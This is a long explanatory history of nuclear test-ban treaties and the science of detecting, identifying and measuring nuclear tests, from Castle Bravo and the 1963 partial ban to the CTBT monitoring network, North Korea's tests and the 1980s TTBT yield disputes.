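The Castle Bravo test gave people a reason to treat nuclear testing as a problem separate from disarmament. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. They had counted on the lithium-6 in the fuel to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and had assumed that the lithium-7 would contribute almost nothing. The lithium-7 produced large amounts of tritium too.

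Radioactive coral dust fell on inhabited islands, and the Americans took two or three days to evacuate them. It also fell on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese tuna boat outside the danger zone the United States had announced. All 23 crew members developed radiation sickness, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. By then Japanese inspectors had found contaminated tuna in the markets. More than 30 million people in Japan, about a third of the population, signed petitions against hydrogen bombs.

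On 2 April 1954 India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a "standstill agreement" on test explosions, even if an agreement to stop producing and stockpiling nuclear weapons had to wait. He asked for much less than Baruch or Gromyko had. No country would have to hand over a factory or destroy a bomb, and other countries would almost certainly notice an explosion like Castle Bravo.

### The argument about fallout

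Over the next few years scientists traced fallout into ordinary food. Strontium-90, a fission product, behaves chemically like calcium. It settled on grass, passed through cows into milk, and ended up in children's bones. Starting in 1958, a citizens' group in St. Louis collected baby teeth to measure it and found that levels had risen in children born during the early 1950s. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists.

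Defenders and critics of testing disagreed much less about the fallout measurements than about what they meant. Defenders, such as the physicist Edward Teller, said that fallout added only a little to natural radiation. Critics replied that even a tiny risk would cause many deaths when multiplied by billions of people over many generations. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, calculated that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would eventually kill about 10,000 people. He assumed that harm is proportional to dose, even at very low doses. Nobody could test this assumption directly, because the extra cancers would be impossible to distinguish from the millions that happen anyway.

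Whoever was right about the numbers, fallout is a reason to stop testing in the open air but not much of a reason to stop testing underground. Many of the protesters also wanted to end the arms race, but the fallout argument, which had won them the most support, did not require that.

### The Conference of Experts

In July and August 1958, scientists from eight countries, four from each side of the Cold War, met in Geneva to decide whether a complete test ban could be monitored. They agreed on a design for a worldwide network of 160 to 170 control posts on land and about ten ships, with instruments to record ground tremors, sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris. Each post would need around 30 specialists, so the network would employ roughly 5,000. The scientists thought it would have a good chance of detecting and identifying explosions as small as one to five kilotons.

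Underground tests were the hardest to verify. Small explosions and earthquakes can produce similar tremors, and the experts expected between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year that could be mistaken for explosions of five kilotons or more. Somebody would have to visit the site to tell which had occurred. The conference left the diplomats to decide who could order a visit and how often.

The experts also had good data from only one fully contained underground explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test in 1957. More American tests in October 1958 suggested that the system would miss more explosions than the experts had thought, and the United States told the Soviet Union this in January 1959. American scientists then worked out that a country could weaken the tremors from a bomb by exploding it in a large underground cavity. The Soviet delegates thought the technical questions were settled, so the new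 findings looked to them like an excuse for backing out.

### A halt without verification

Meanwhile the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had stopped testing. The Soviet Union declared a halt in March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests, but the United States and Britain had tests planned and carried on. In August Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a treaty would begin. Both superpowers hurried to test before the deadline. The United States set off 37 devices in Nevada in about seven weeks, and the Soviet Union's last two tests before it stopped came in the first days of November.

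Nobody had built any of the Geneva control posts, so each government relied on its own instruments and on the other side's word. There is no good evidence that the Soviet Union secretly tested during the moratorium, but American instruments could not have ruled out small underground explosions. The United States itself came close to breaking the moratorium. From 1960, scientists at Los Alamos secretly ran a few dozen experiments that released very small amounts of nuclear energy, and Eisenhower approved them on the grounds that they weren't weapon tests. Such experiments would be illegal under the American reading of the 1996 test ban treaty.

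Eisenhower announced at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which had never joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On 30 August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union announced that it would test again, and it began two days later. By early November it had carried out more than fifty tests, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, at about 50 megatons.

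Preparations on that scale take months, so Soviet engineers must have been at work while Soviet diplomats were still negotiating. President John F. Kennedy promised "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". But inspectors looking for secret explosions would not have prevented the Soviet Union from resuming tests, because it did so openly. The moratorium did not ban preparations for testing, so the side that prepared first gained a lead of several months.

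### Three inspections or seven

The treaty talks had stalled over who could send inspectors. Soviet negotiators wanted a veto over each visit. In 1959 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested getting around this with a fixed number of visits a year, which the other side could use wherever it had suspicions. The negotiators then argued about the number.

In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year and three automatic seismic stations on Soviet soil. He believed the Americans had hinted that they would accept this. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, remembered mentioning eight to ten inspections. By February 1963 the United States had lowered its demand to seven. Khrushchev complained that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three and that the Americans had then made him look foolish.

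Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that neither number came from seismologists, and that each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government could accept. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose that instruments left 70 unexplained tremors a year in the Soviet Union, that ten of them were secret tests, that inspectors chose sites at random, and that visiting a test site always exposed the test. Seven inspections would catch at least one test about 68% of the time, and three would do so about 37% of the time. Even a 37% chance of being caught might deter a cautious government from cheating, while a suspicious government might consider 68% too low to rely on.

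Both leaders also faced resistance at home. Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate, where many members thought seven inspections were already too few, and Soviet officials saw every visit as a chance to spy. Even a compromise on five inspections might well have failed to produce a complete ban in 1963, because the two sides hadn't agreed on how large an area inspectors could search or how they would get there.

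### Leaving out underground tests

In April 1959 Eisenhower proposed a ban on atmospheric tests alone, and Kennedy and Macmillan proposed a similar ban in 1961. Khrushchev rejected both. On 2 July 1963 he accepted the idea, and negotiators in Moscow agreed on a text in eleven days.

The technical case for a partial ban had hardly changed since 1959, so the reasons for the Soviet change of mind were probably political. The missile crisis had frightened both leaders. Both countries had just completed large series of atmospheric tests and had less to lose by stopping. Khrushchev was also quarrelling with China and had more use for an agreement with the West. Kennedy worried about the spread of nuclear weapons and warned in March 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s, according to Carl Robichaud in Asterisk magazine. These motives are hard to rank.

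Leaving underground tests out of the ban removed the need for inspectors because the remaining kinds of test could be detected from outside the testing country. An explosion in the atmosphere throws up radioactive debris that the wind carries across borders. The United States discovered the first Soviet test this way in 1949, when an air force plane collected debris over the Pacific. The PTBT therefore contains no verification provisions. It allows underground tests as long as they spread no radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. Any party can withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

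Kennedy won the support of his military chiefs by promising them a vigorous programme of underground tests, strong weapons laboratories and the ability to resume atmospheric testing quickly. The Senate approved the treaty in September by 80 votes to 19.

### What the treaty achieved

The PTBT helped bring about what the fallout protesters had most wanted, a lasting drop in fallout. The UN's scientific committee on radiation estimates that the average person's yearly dose from fallout peaked in 1963 at 0.11 millisieverts, about a twentieth of the dose from natural sources, and later fell by more than nine-tenths. The treaty was not the only cause, since the superpowers had already stopped testing in the atmosphere at the end of 1962. But the 1958 moratorium had lasted less than three years, and after the treaty neither superpower resumed atmospheric testing.

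Testing sped up after the treaty, from an average of about 32 tests a year up to 1963 to about 44 a year from 1964 to 1996. The treaty made very large explosions impractical and ended experiments in space, but the laboratories could still use underground tests to develop most of the warheads they wanted, including the smaller ones that let a single missile strike several targets.

France and China refused to sign. They saw the treaty as protecting the lead of its three original parties, which had carried out nearly all the tests until then. China tested its first bomb in October 1964. France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

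The treaty may also have delayed a complete ban by reducing fallout. Once strontium levels in milk began to fall, the campaign against testing lost much of its public support, and a treaty banning underground tests did not open for signature until 1996.

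## How is a nuclear test detected, identified and measured?

In 1963 nobody could reliably tell a small underground test from an earthquake without visiting the site. Seismologists in other countries can now usually tell the difference, at least for explosions above about 500 tonnes of TNT. Much of the evidence comes from North Korea's six underground tests, all of which foreign instruments recorded. The largest, on 3 September 2017, illustrates each step, though one failed, as the international network reported no radioactive gas from the test.

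### From the explosion to the seismometer

North Korea set off the 2017 device in a tunnel several hundred metres below Mount Mantap. An explosion like this vaporises the surrounding rock and opens a cavity, and its shock wave crushes and cracks the rock further out. Beyond that, the shock is too weak to break the rock and travels on as ordinary seismic waves, which carry a tiny fraction of the bomb's energy.

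P waves arrive first, squeezing and stretching the rock along their direction of travel, as sound does in air. S waves follow and shake the rock from side to side. Surface waves arrive last, and a single rise and fall of the ground can take 20 seconds.

P waves from North Korea's nuclear test at Mount Mantap took 11 minutes to reach Norway, 7,360 kilometres away, according to *Summing up the nuclear test in North Korea on 3 September 2017* (2017) by NORSAR, a Norwegian observatory that monitors nuclear tests. Sixty years earlier, the US Atomic Energy Commission had announced that its first fully contained underground test was detected no more than 400 kilometres away. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) recounts that seismologists protested and the commission changed the figure to 3,700 kilometres, based on a recording from Alaska. That recording was poor evidence because it showed many other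 signals of similar size within 24 hours.

As the Alaskan recording illustrates, wind, ocean waves and traffic constantly shake the ground, so a computer has to pick signals out of the noise. It compares the average strength of the shaking over a short period with the average over a longer one, and reports a signal when the ratio passes a threshold.

Many stations are arrays, groups of sensors spread over a few hundred metres to more than 40 kilometres. A wave from a distant event reaches the sensors one after another, so software can line up the recordings and add them together, which strengthens the signal relative to the noise. At best, the signal-to-noise ratio improves by the square root of the number of sensors (Kitov, 2026, *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*), so an array of 16 can detect a signal about a quarter as strong as a single sensor could. The order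 in which the wave reaches the sensors also shows roughly where it came from.

Software then searches for a place and time that would account for the arrivals at several stations. The CTBT's data centre in Vienna used 22 arrivals to locate North Korea's 2006 test and 189 to locate its 2017 test, according to *Distinguishing the aftershock sequences of the DPRK5 and DPRK6 underground nuclear tests* (Kitov, 2021). Waves travel faster through some regions than others, which can shift the calculated position by many kilometres. Starting in 1999, Frode Ringdal of NORSAR led specialists from about twenty countries in work to correct for these differences. Explosions at the same site are much easier to place relative to one another, because their waves cross nearly the same rock. Kitov puts North Korea's last five tests within a circle about two kilometres across.

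### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Nobody can bury a bomb more than about ten kilometres down, so a reliable depth estimate is enough to identify many events as earthquakes. For shallow events, seismologists look at how the source moved the rock. An explosion pushes outward in all directions and makes strong P waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other along a fault, and this shearing makes strong S waves and surface waves.

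The older of the two main methods compares two kinds of magnitude. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale on which one unit means a tenfold difference in wave size, after correcting for distance. Body-wave magnitude (mb) is based on P waves that vibrate about once a second, and surface-wave magnitude (Ms) on surface waves that take about 20 seconds per cycle. An explosion produces weak surface waves because it lasts less than a second and starts from a small volume of rock. An earthquake with equally strong P waves produces much stronger surface waves because the fault may slip for several seconds along kilometres of its length.

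For the 2017 test, the data centre measured an mb of 6.07 and an Ms of 4.91. An earthquake with the same mb would typically have an Ms near 6, so the test's surface waves were about a tenth as strong as such an earthquake's.

This comparison is less reliable for small explosions. The data centre has no surface-wave magnitude for the 2006 test. The 2009 test had an mb of 4.51 and an Ms of 3.56. These values placed it uncomfortably close to the earthquakes by the dividing line then in use, which seismologists later moved.

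For weaker events, seismologists use stations within a few hundred kilometres and compare the P waves with the S waves. An explosion in perfectly uniform rock would make no S waves, but real explosions make some because rock cracks unevenly and P waves partly turn into S waves when they cross from one layer into another. At high frequencies, though, S waves are usually much weaker relative to P waves in an explosion than in an earthquake.

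In *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks*, Kitov and Rozhkov (2017) tried this on the six North Korean tests and six of their aftershocks, using stations in South Korea, China and Russia about 400 kilometres away. At frequencies above four vibrations a second, the explosions and aftershocks differed so much that the chance of confusing them was negligible, even though the smallest aftershock had a magnitude of only about 2.4. But these aftershocks came from rock that the explosions had just damaged, and Kitov and Rozhkov caution that the result may not apply to natural earthquakes in the area.

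The collapse of the cavity can also help identify a test. About eight and a half minutes after the 2017 explosion, stations recorded a second event of magnitude 4.1. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *The rise, collapse, and compaction of Mt. Mantap*, found that recordings of the second event, turned upside down and enlarged sixty times, closely matched those of the explosion. One would expect this if the explosion had pushed rock outward and the second event was rock falling inward. Radar satellites showed that parts of the mountain had moved sideways by up to 3.5 metres.

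None of this distinguishes a nuclear explosion from a chemical one. In the early 1990s some experts feared that industrial blasts would swamp the monitoring system, since mining and construction used about five million tonnes of explosive a year. A few hundred blasts a year exceeded a kiloton. *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) showed that the number of detectable blasts was only about a hundredth of what those charge sizes implied. Mines normally fire many small charges in quick succession, which breaks rock well but makes weak seismic waves. The typical industrial blast is 1.5 to 2 magnitude units below a single well-buried charge of the same total size.

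There are exceptions, such as the two charges of roughly a kiloton each that Soviet engineers fired five seconds apart in 1989 while building a dam in Kyrgyzstan. The blast measured magnitude 4.8, and one like it would need explaining under a test ban.

### From magnitude to yield

Magnitude rises with the logarithm of the yield. For explosions in hard rock at Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, Khalturin and colleagues give a relation from earlier research, where Y is the yield in kilotons:

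mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log10(Y)

The yield in kilotons is 10^((magnitude − 4.45) / 0.75). The data centre's magnitude for North Korea's 2006 test was 4.08, which gives 10^−0.49, or about 0.3 kilotons. The 2017 test had a magnitude of 6.07, which gives 10^2.16, or about 145 kilotons.

In *Yield Estimates for the Six North Korean Nuclear Tests*, Voytan, Lay and colleagues collected earlier estimates, which ranged from 0.5 to 2 kilotons for the 2006 test and from 30 to 300 kilotons for the 2017 test. They prefer 1.4 and 250 kilotons. If those figures are right, the hard-rock formula underestimates the yield of the first test by a factor of more than four and that of the last by a factor of less than two.

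Part of the difference arises because the upper mantle under Nevada is hot and absorbs more of the waves. An explosion there registers about half a magnitude unit lower than the same explosion at Semipalatinsk, and this gap was later central to a dispute over Soviet compliance with the TTBT. For North Korea, NORSAR used a constant of 4.3, borrowed from the Soviet test site in the Arctic, instead of 4.45. The table applies these relations to both tests.

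| Relation | Site it comes from | 2006 test | 2017 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log10(Y) | Semipalatinsk | 0.3 kt | 145 kt |
| mb = 4.3 + 0.75 log10(Y) | Novaya Zemlya, in the Russian Arctic | 0.5 kt | 230 kt |
| mb = 3.92 + 0.81 log10(Y) | Nevada | 1.6 kt | 450 kt |
| mb = 4.13 + 0.9 log10(Y) | North Korea, fitted by Voytan and colleagues | 1.5 kt | 260 kt |

The first three rows use the data centre's magnitudes. The last row uses the US Geological Survey's magnitudes, 4.3 and 6.3, because Voytan and colleagues fitted their relation to them. That relation doesn't independently confirm their estimates, because they derived it from those estimates.

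Depth probably explains why the hard-rock formula is less accurate for the 2006 test. The weight of the rock above squeezes the cavity that the explosion creates, so a deeply buried explosion makes weaker waves than one of the same yield at a normal depth. In Nevada, American testers normally buried a one-kiloton device at least about 120 metres down and increased the depth with the cube root of the yield. By that rule, 1.4 kilotons needs about 135 metres, but Voytan and colleagues estimate that the 2006 device was at about 430 metres. For 250 kilotons, the rule gives about 760 metres, close to the 710 they estimate for 2017.

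Wang and colleagues used the satellite measurements to estimate a shallower depth for the 2017 test, about 450 metres. Their best estimate of the yield was 191 kilotons. Increasing the assumed depth from 350 to 550 metres raised the estimate from 171 to 209 kilotons, and doubling the assumed amount of gas-filled space in the rock raised it by 8%. With other uncertainties included, their range was 120 to 304 kilotons.

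An error of only 0.1 in magnitude also changes the estimated yield by about a third. NORSAR's *Large nuclear test in North Korea on 3 September 2017* (2017) first put the test at magnitude 5.8 and 120 kilotons, but the observatory soon revised this to 6.1 and 250 kilotons. KGOU (2017), an Oklahoma radio station, reported that the CTBTO, which rarely publishes yields, gave a range of 100 to 600 kilotons. AGU's *2017 North Korean nuclear test order of magnitude larger than previous tests* mentions a reported US intelligence estimate of 140 kilotons and says that American agencies usually allow for an error of a factor of two either way.

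The tests' relative sizes are much better known than their absolute yields. Voytan and colleagues estimate that the 2017 explosion was about thirteen times as large as the one a year earlier, and this ratio depends less on assumptions about the rock. To determine the absolute yields, seismologists would need an independently measured yield for at least one explosion at the site, which North Korea has never provided. They are still improving the relations between seismic magnitude and yield for other sites. In *Magnitude-yield relation for Soviet Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, Peacock (2026) derived a new one from Soviet civilian explosions with announced yields.

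### Radioactive gas

Seismic waves can show that an explosion took place, but only radioactive material can show that it was nuclear. After an explosion in the open air, monitoring stations collect radioactive particles by pumping air through a filter and measure the gamma rays the filter gives off. When the explosion is underground, the rock traps nearly all of these particles.

Xenon is more likely to escape because it is a noble gas, so it hardly reacts with anything and can seep up through cracks. Stations test the air for four radioactive forms of xenon that fission produces. Their half-lives are about nine hours for xenon-135, two days for xenon-133m, five days for xenon-133 and twelve days for xenon-131m. Because they decay at different rates, their proportions change with time, which helps analysts estimate when the fission happened. The proportions also help to rule out nuclear reactors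 and medical isotope factories, which release xenon too. Analysts then use weather records to work out where the air had been.

Monitoring stations detected radioactive xenon after some of North Korea's tests but not others. About two weeks after the 2006 explosion, a station at Yellowknife in Canada picked up xenon-133 that analysts traced to North Korea. In April 2013, about 55 days after that year's test, a station at Takasaki in Japan detected xenon-133 and xenon-131m. By then only about one part in 1,400 of the original xenon-133 would have remained, compared with one part in 25 of the xenon-131m, and the mixture fitted an explosion in February. The stations found nothing they could tie to the 2009 test. After the September 2017 test, NORSAR reported later that month that no station in the network had found radioactive material from the explosion.

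A bigger explosion does not necessarily leak more gas, because it can melt and compress the surrounding rock into a better seal. Kitov thinks the cavity at Mount Mantap collapsed into a column of rubble that did not reach the surface. The absence of xenon is therefore weak evidence that a blast was not nuclear, but the right mixture of xenon isotopes in air that came from the blast site is very strong evidence that it was.

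### Sound in water and air

Hydroacoustic stations detect explosions in the ocean. Sound travels slowest at a certain depth, and sound waves that leave this layer bend back towards it. They can therefore cross an entire ocean with little loss, so eleven stations are enough to cover the whole world. An underwater explosion also creates a gas bubble that repeatedly expands and collapses, producing pulses that are easy to distinguish from the signal of an earthquake. In November 2017 two of these stations, thousands of kilometres away, recorded the loss of the Argentine submarine *San Juan*. Their data helped searchers find the wreck a year later.

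Infrasound is sound too low for people to hear. Monitoring stations pick it up as tiny changes in air pressure, mainly to detect explosions in the atmosphere. In 2013 about twenty stations recorded the meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia with an energy of roughly 500 kilotons. An underground explosion can also jolt the surface enough to make infrasound, and researchers have used that infrasound to help estimate the depth of North Korean tests. Dahlman (2013), in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons*, expects infrasound to be more important for studying the atmosphere than for monitoring tests.

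### The International Monitoring System and its data centre

The CTBT provides for 170 seismic, 11 hydroacoustic, 60 infrasound and 80 radionuclide stations, along with 16 laboratories that analyse radionuclide samples. Fifty of the seismic stations form the primary network, and the rest help refine its results. In February 2026, 307 of the 337 facilities were certified and operating (CTBTO, 2026).

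The stations send their data to the International Data Centre in Vienna, which shares the data and its own analysis with all member states. So even a country with no spy satellites or seismologists of its own gets the same recordings as the United States. Software compiles a list of events in three stages, and analysts then check it. According to Kitov, about 60% of the events in the final bulletin start from this list, and the rest come from other procedures, including analysts' own searches. The data centre can flag events that look like earthquakes, but the treaty leaves governments to judge whether there was a violation.

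The CTBTO says the system can identify events consistent with a nuclear explosion of about 500 tonnes or more, which corresponds to a magnitude of about 4.2 in hard rock. Coverage varies by region. Kitov estimates that in a region that includes western China, the bulletin is complete down to about magnitude 4.0, or 250 tonnes by the same formula. These figures assume that the tester does not try to muffle the explosion by decoupling. Console reports that the 1958 Geneva network, which was never built, would probably have reached magnitude 3, or only about 12 tonnes by the hard-rock formula.

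Analysts can detect events below the official limit by using an earlier recording as a template. Two events at the same spot send waves through the same rock and leave very similar traces, so a computer can find a faint copy of the first trace in the noise. Kitov says this lowers the detection threshold about tenfold. His study of North Korea found around a hundred aftershocks, nearly all below magnitude 3. In other trials, analysts using the method confirmed 50% to 70% more events than the official bulletin listed. But the method needs an earlier event nearby, so it is better suited to watching known test sites than to finding new ones.

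Baker found no known major failure of the monitoring system. This is good evidence about tests the size of North Korea's but weak evidence about very small ones, since a test that every instrument missed would not appear in the record. Governments can also use data from stations outside the official network. Voytan and colleagues drew on a public archive with recordings of the 2017 test from more than 2,500 stations, and Dahlman thinks scientific networks could eventually outperform the treaty's own.

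### On-site inspection

Once the CTBT is in force, a party can base a request for an inspection on the monitoring system's data, on a state's own lawfully obtained technical information, or on both, but not on espionage. An Executive Council of 51 states then has 96 hours to decide, and at least 30 must vote in favour. This rule is a compromise between the United States, which wanted inspections to go ahead unless the council voted to stop them, and China, which wanted the council to vote to approve each one. Under it, 22 members can block an inspection by voting against it or abstaining.

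If the council approves, inspectors must arrive within six days of the request, and the accused state must let them in. They may search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres that is no more than 50 kilometres across. The team may have up to 40 members in the country at a time, not counting extra people for drilling. Nobody from the accusing or accused state can serve on it, but the accuser may send an observer if the accused agrees.

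Inspectors start with the methods that disturb the site least. They fly over the area, look for new roads or cracked ground, take samples, and set up seismometers to detect aftershocks. After 25 days they report to the council, and they can continue to day 60 unless a majority stops them. They need majority approval to extend the inspection by up to 70 days or to drill into a suspected cavity for radioactive debris.

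The accused state can keep inspectors out of sensitive places, but each restricted site may cover no more than four square kilometres, and together they may cover no more than 50. The council can make a state that requests a frivolous inspection pay for it.

The deadlines are short because some of the evidence fades. Besides xenon, inspectors would look for argon-37, which forms when neutrons from the explosion strike calcium in the rock. Half of it decays in about 35 days. Aftershocks usually die away too, but North Korea's have been unusually persistent, and Kitov counted 22 between January and October 2021, more than three years after the last test. The CTBTO rehearsed full inspections in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, but no team has yet worked in a country that was trying to hide something.

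### The Group of Scientific Experts

Scientists designed and tried out much of the seismic network before governments agreed on the treaty. In the early 1970s, experts met occasionally in Geneva to discuss how to monitor a test ban. After a 1973 meeting, two Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce a working system. Sweden and other countries pressed for a permanent group, and in July 1976 the Geneva disarmament conference created the Group of Scientific Experts. Its job was to specify an international monitoring system, although negotiations on a comprehensive ban had not yet begun.

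For political reasons the conference restricted the group to seismology. The Soviet Union missed the first session but joined within about a year. By 1978 the group had settled on a design with more than 50 stations, a system for exchanging data, and international centres to process it.

The technology of the time could barely support this. Analysts at each station read the seismograms by eye and sent arrival times and amplitudes by telex, over a network built for weather reports. They planned to share full recordings only on request, for events of special interest.

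The group tested the design in three worldwide trials. In 1984, 75 stations in 37 countries sent measurements to experimental centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. In the second trial, in 1991, the group added a centre in Canberra and exchanged full recordings by satellite, at about three megabytes a day, compared with 36 gigabytes today. The group then simplified the design so that about 50 primary stations would transmit continuously, about 100 others would send data when asked, and a single centre would handle all the data.

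The third trial began full operation on 1 January 1995 (Ringdal, 1996), while diplomats were still negotiating the treaty. Sixty countries took part, according to Dahlman. The prototype data centre, near Washington, ran until early 2000 and listed 99,212 events, more than fifty a day. Its software was then transferred to Vienna.

Dahlman chaired the group from 1983 to 1996, so he is not a neutral judge of its value. He attributes the group's success to its long mandate, its stable leadership (two chairmen in twenty years) and its official status, which persuaded governments to pay for stations. He also stresses that governments could take part without committing to negotiate. That made joining easier, but it also meant the group could work for two decades while the nuclear powers kept testing.

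Infrasound and xenon detection, two monitoring methods outside the group's mandate, offer a rough comparison. Dahlman writes that both were still at an early stage when governments negotiated the treaty. Scientists had to do much of the work on them after 1996.

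## What happened when one side accused the other of cheating?

Throughout the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's 150-kiloton limit on underground tests. The dispute died down after each superpower let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. In February 2026 the US government accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test at Lop Nur on 22 June 2020. That dispute is unresolved, and the main public evidence for the charge is a very faint seismic signal.

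### A limit without calibration

American and Soviet negotiators wrote the TTBT in five weeks in Moscow in 1974, because President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wanted a treaty to sign at their July summit. They left the yield limit to the two leaders. *The Politics of Verification* (Van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had recommended 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Overnight Henry Kissinger, by then secretary of state, learned that the defence secretary insisted on at least 150, and he raised the offer before the Soviet side had answered. Foreign stations could easily have monitored any of the three limits, but the highest interfered least with American weapon design.

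The limit took effect only in 1976, and both countries used the delay to test larger devices. American laboratories got enough data to certify the warheads for two new missiles, and they assumed that Soviet laboratories had done much the same.

A second treaty, signed in 1976, dealt with civilian explosions, which Soviet engineers were using to put out oil-well fires and hoped to use to dig canals. Nobody could tell from a distance whether an explosion was meant to dig a canal or test a warhead. *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, by Ifft, who was deputy head of the American team in 1974, explains that the negotiators got around this by having each country declare its weapon test sites. Any nuclear explosion inside those sites counted as a weapon test, and any explosion elsewhere counted as peaceful. The same 150-kiloton limit applied to each device in both cases.

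The negotiators knew that distant stations could not measure yields precisely, so they agreed to exchange the yields and locations of two past tests from each geologically distinct part of their test sites, which would let each side calibrate its instruments. They also agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations, because even weapon designers can't predict a yield exactly.

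But the two countries were to exchange data only when they ratified the treaty, and the United States didn't ratify it. President Jimmy Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate because he wanted a complete ban instead. President Ronald Reagan did not want further limits on testing, and his officials said the treaty could not be verified as it stood. Both countries observed the limit for more than a decade without the data they had agreed they needed to check it.

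### Why Soviet tests looked too large

Soon after the limit took effect, the US Air Force office that monitors foreign tests began reporting Soviet yields well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the charge.

Evernden and Marsh (1987) noted that the United States had published enough yields from its own tests to give a good formula for estimating yield from seismic magnitude in Nevada, but it had no such data for Semipalatinsk, the Soviet test site. The mantle beneath Semipalatinsk is cooler and absorbs less of the seismic waves, so an explosion there looks larger than an equal one in Nevada. The Nevada formula therefore overestimates Soviet yields unless analysts correct for the difference.

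American officials had known about this kind of error since the 1960s. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device called Longshot on an Alaskan island where the rock also absorbs little energy, and the Nevada formula gave its yield as 300 kilotons.

The formulas in the previous section show how large the error could be for a Soviet test exactly at the legal limit:

- Magnitude at Semipalatinsk: 4.45 + 0.75 × log10(150) = 6.08
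- Magnitude of the same explosion in Nevada: 3.92 + 0.81 × log10(150) = 5.68

An analyst who put the Soviet magnitude of 6.08 into the Nevada formula without correcting it would get a yield of 10^((6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81), or about 470 kilotons. In general, an error of *e* magnitude units multiplies the estimated yield by 10^(*e* / 0.81).

| Error in magnitude | Estimated yield is too high by a factor of | A 150-kiloton test looks like |
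|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 200 kt |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 265 kt |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 350 kt |
| 0.4 | 3.1 | 470 kt |

In 1977 the Air Force office's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a correction for geology. To be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests, it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested. Under the formulas above, that leaves an error of 0.2 in magnitude. A legal test of 150 kilotons would look like 265 kilotons, and any test above about 80 kilotons would look like a violation. The official American formula was secret, so the real figures may have differed somewhat.

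A low correction is a reasonable choice for someone who thinks missing a violation is much worse than making a false accusation. But officials later treated these deliberately high estimates as evidence of cheating. British seismologists corrected more fully for the geology and got lower yields, and Ifft writes that it took years of "yield wars" before the American side accepted that the British were more accurate. Even with the best correction, a few Soviet tests came out above 150 kilotons, but Van der Vink and Paine found no more of these than random scatter would produce if every test had been legal.

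### What a factor of two meant

US officials described seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and more than half between 118 and 190. The Nixon and Ford administrations thought this was good enough because monitors would notice a series of illegal tests, and a single undetected test would be of little value to the Soviet Union.

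In the 1980s, Defense Department witnesses told Congress that the Soviet Union could cheat within the same range of uncertainty. They said a test that looked like 150 kilotons might really be 300.

Van der Vink and Paine object that a government planning a 300-kiloton test could not count on it registering as 150 kilotons or less. The chance of that was under one in 40, and the test was just as likely to register as more than 600. Neither man was neutral. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group that campaigned for a complete test ban, and van der Vink worked for a consortium of seismologists.

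The point is stronger for a whole weapons programme, which usually needs several tests. If the errors were independent, the chance that three 300-kiloton tests would all register as legal would be about one in 64,000. But this covers only random errors. A wrong correction for geology shifts every estimate in the same direction, so more tests don't expose it. To detect it, analysts need an explosion at the site whose yield they know from another source.

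The accusers had some grounds for suspicion. Arms Control Wonk's *Joint Verification Experiments*, which is generally scornful of the charge, acknowledges that the Soviet Union cheated on other agreements. It built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk where a missile-defence treaty forbade one, and ran a secret biological weapons programme. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated Soviet violations of the TTBT as fact and complained that the treaty offered no guarantee of verification.

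But the official findings were weak. A committee advising the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency said that the evidence was ambiguous and that it could not reach a definitive conclusion, but still found a "likely violation". In 1988 the agency's director told Congress that the reason for calling violations likely was that the United States could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. The same reasoning would make violations likely for any country whose compliance is hard to measure.

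### Private seismometers and a crushed cable

The idea of putting instruments near the test sites dated back to at least 1979, when American negotiators proposed a US seismic station in the Russian city of Obninsk and the Soviet Union accepted. The United States then withheld the equipment because of export controls it imposed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

In January 1986 Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council revived the idea, proposing that "ordinary citizen scientists" set up three seismic stations near the Nevada test site and a similar group near a Soviet test site. Yevgeny Velikhov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to work with him, and they began setting up stations that year. The Soviet Union had halted its tests in August 1985 and was urging the United States to do the same. According to Arms Control Wonk, the Reagan administration could hardly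 stay out of it once private citizens had found a way to investigate its accusations.

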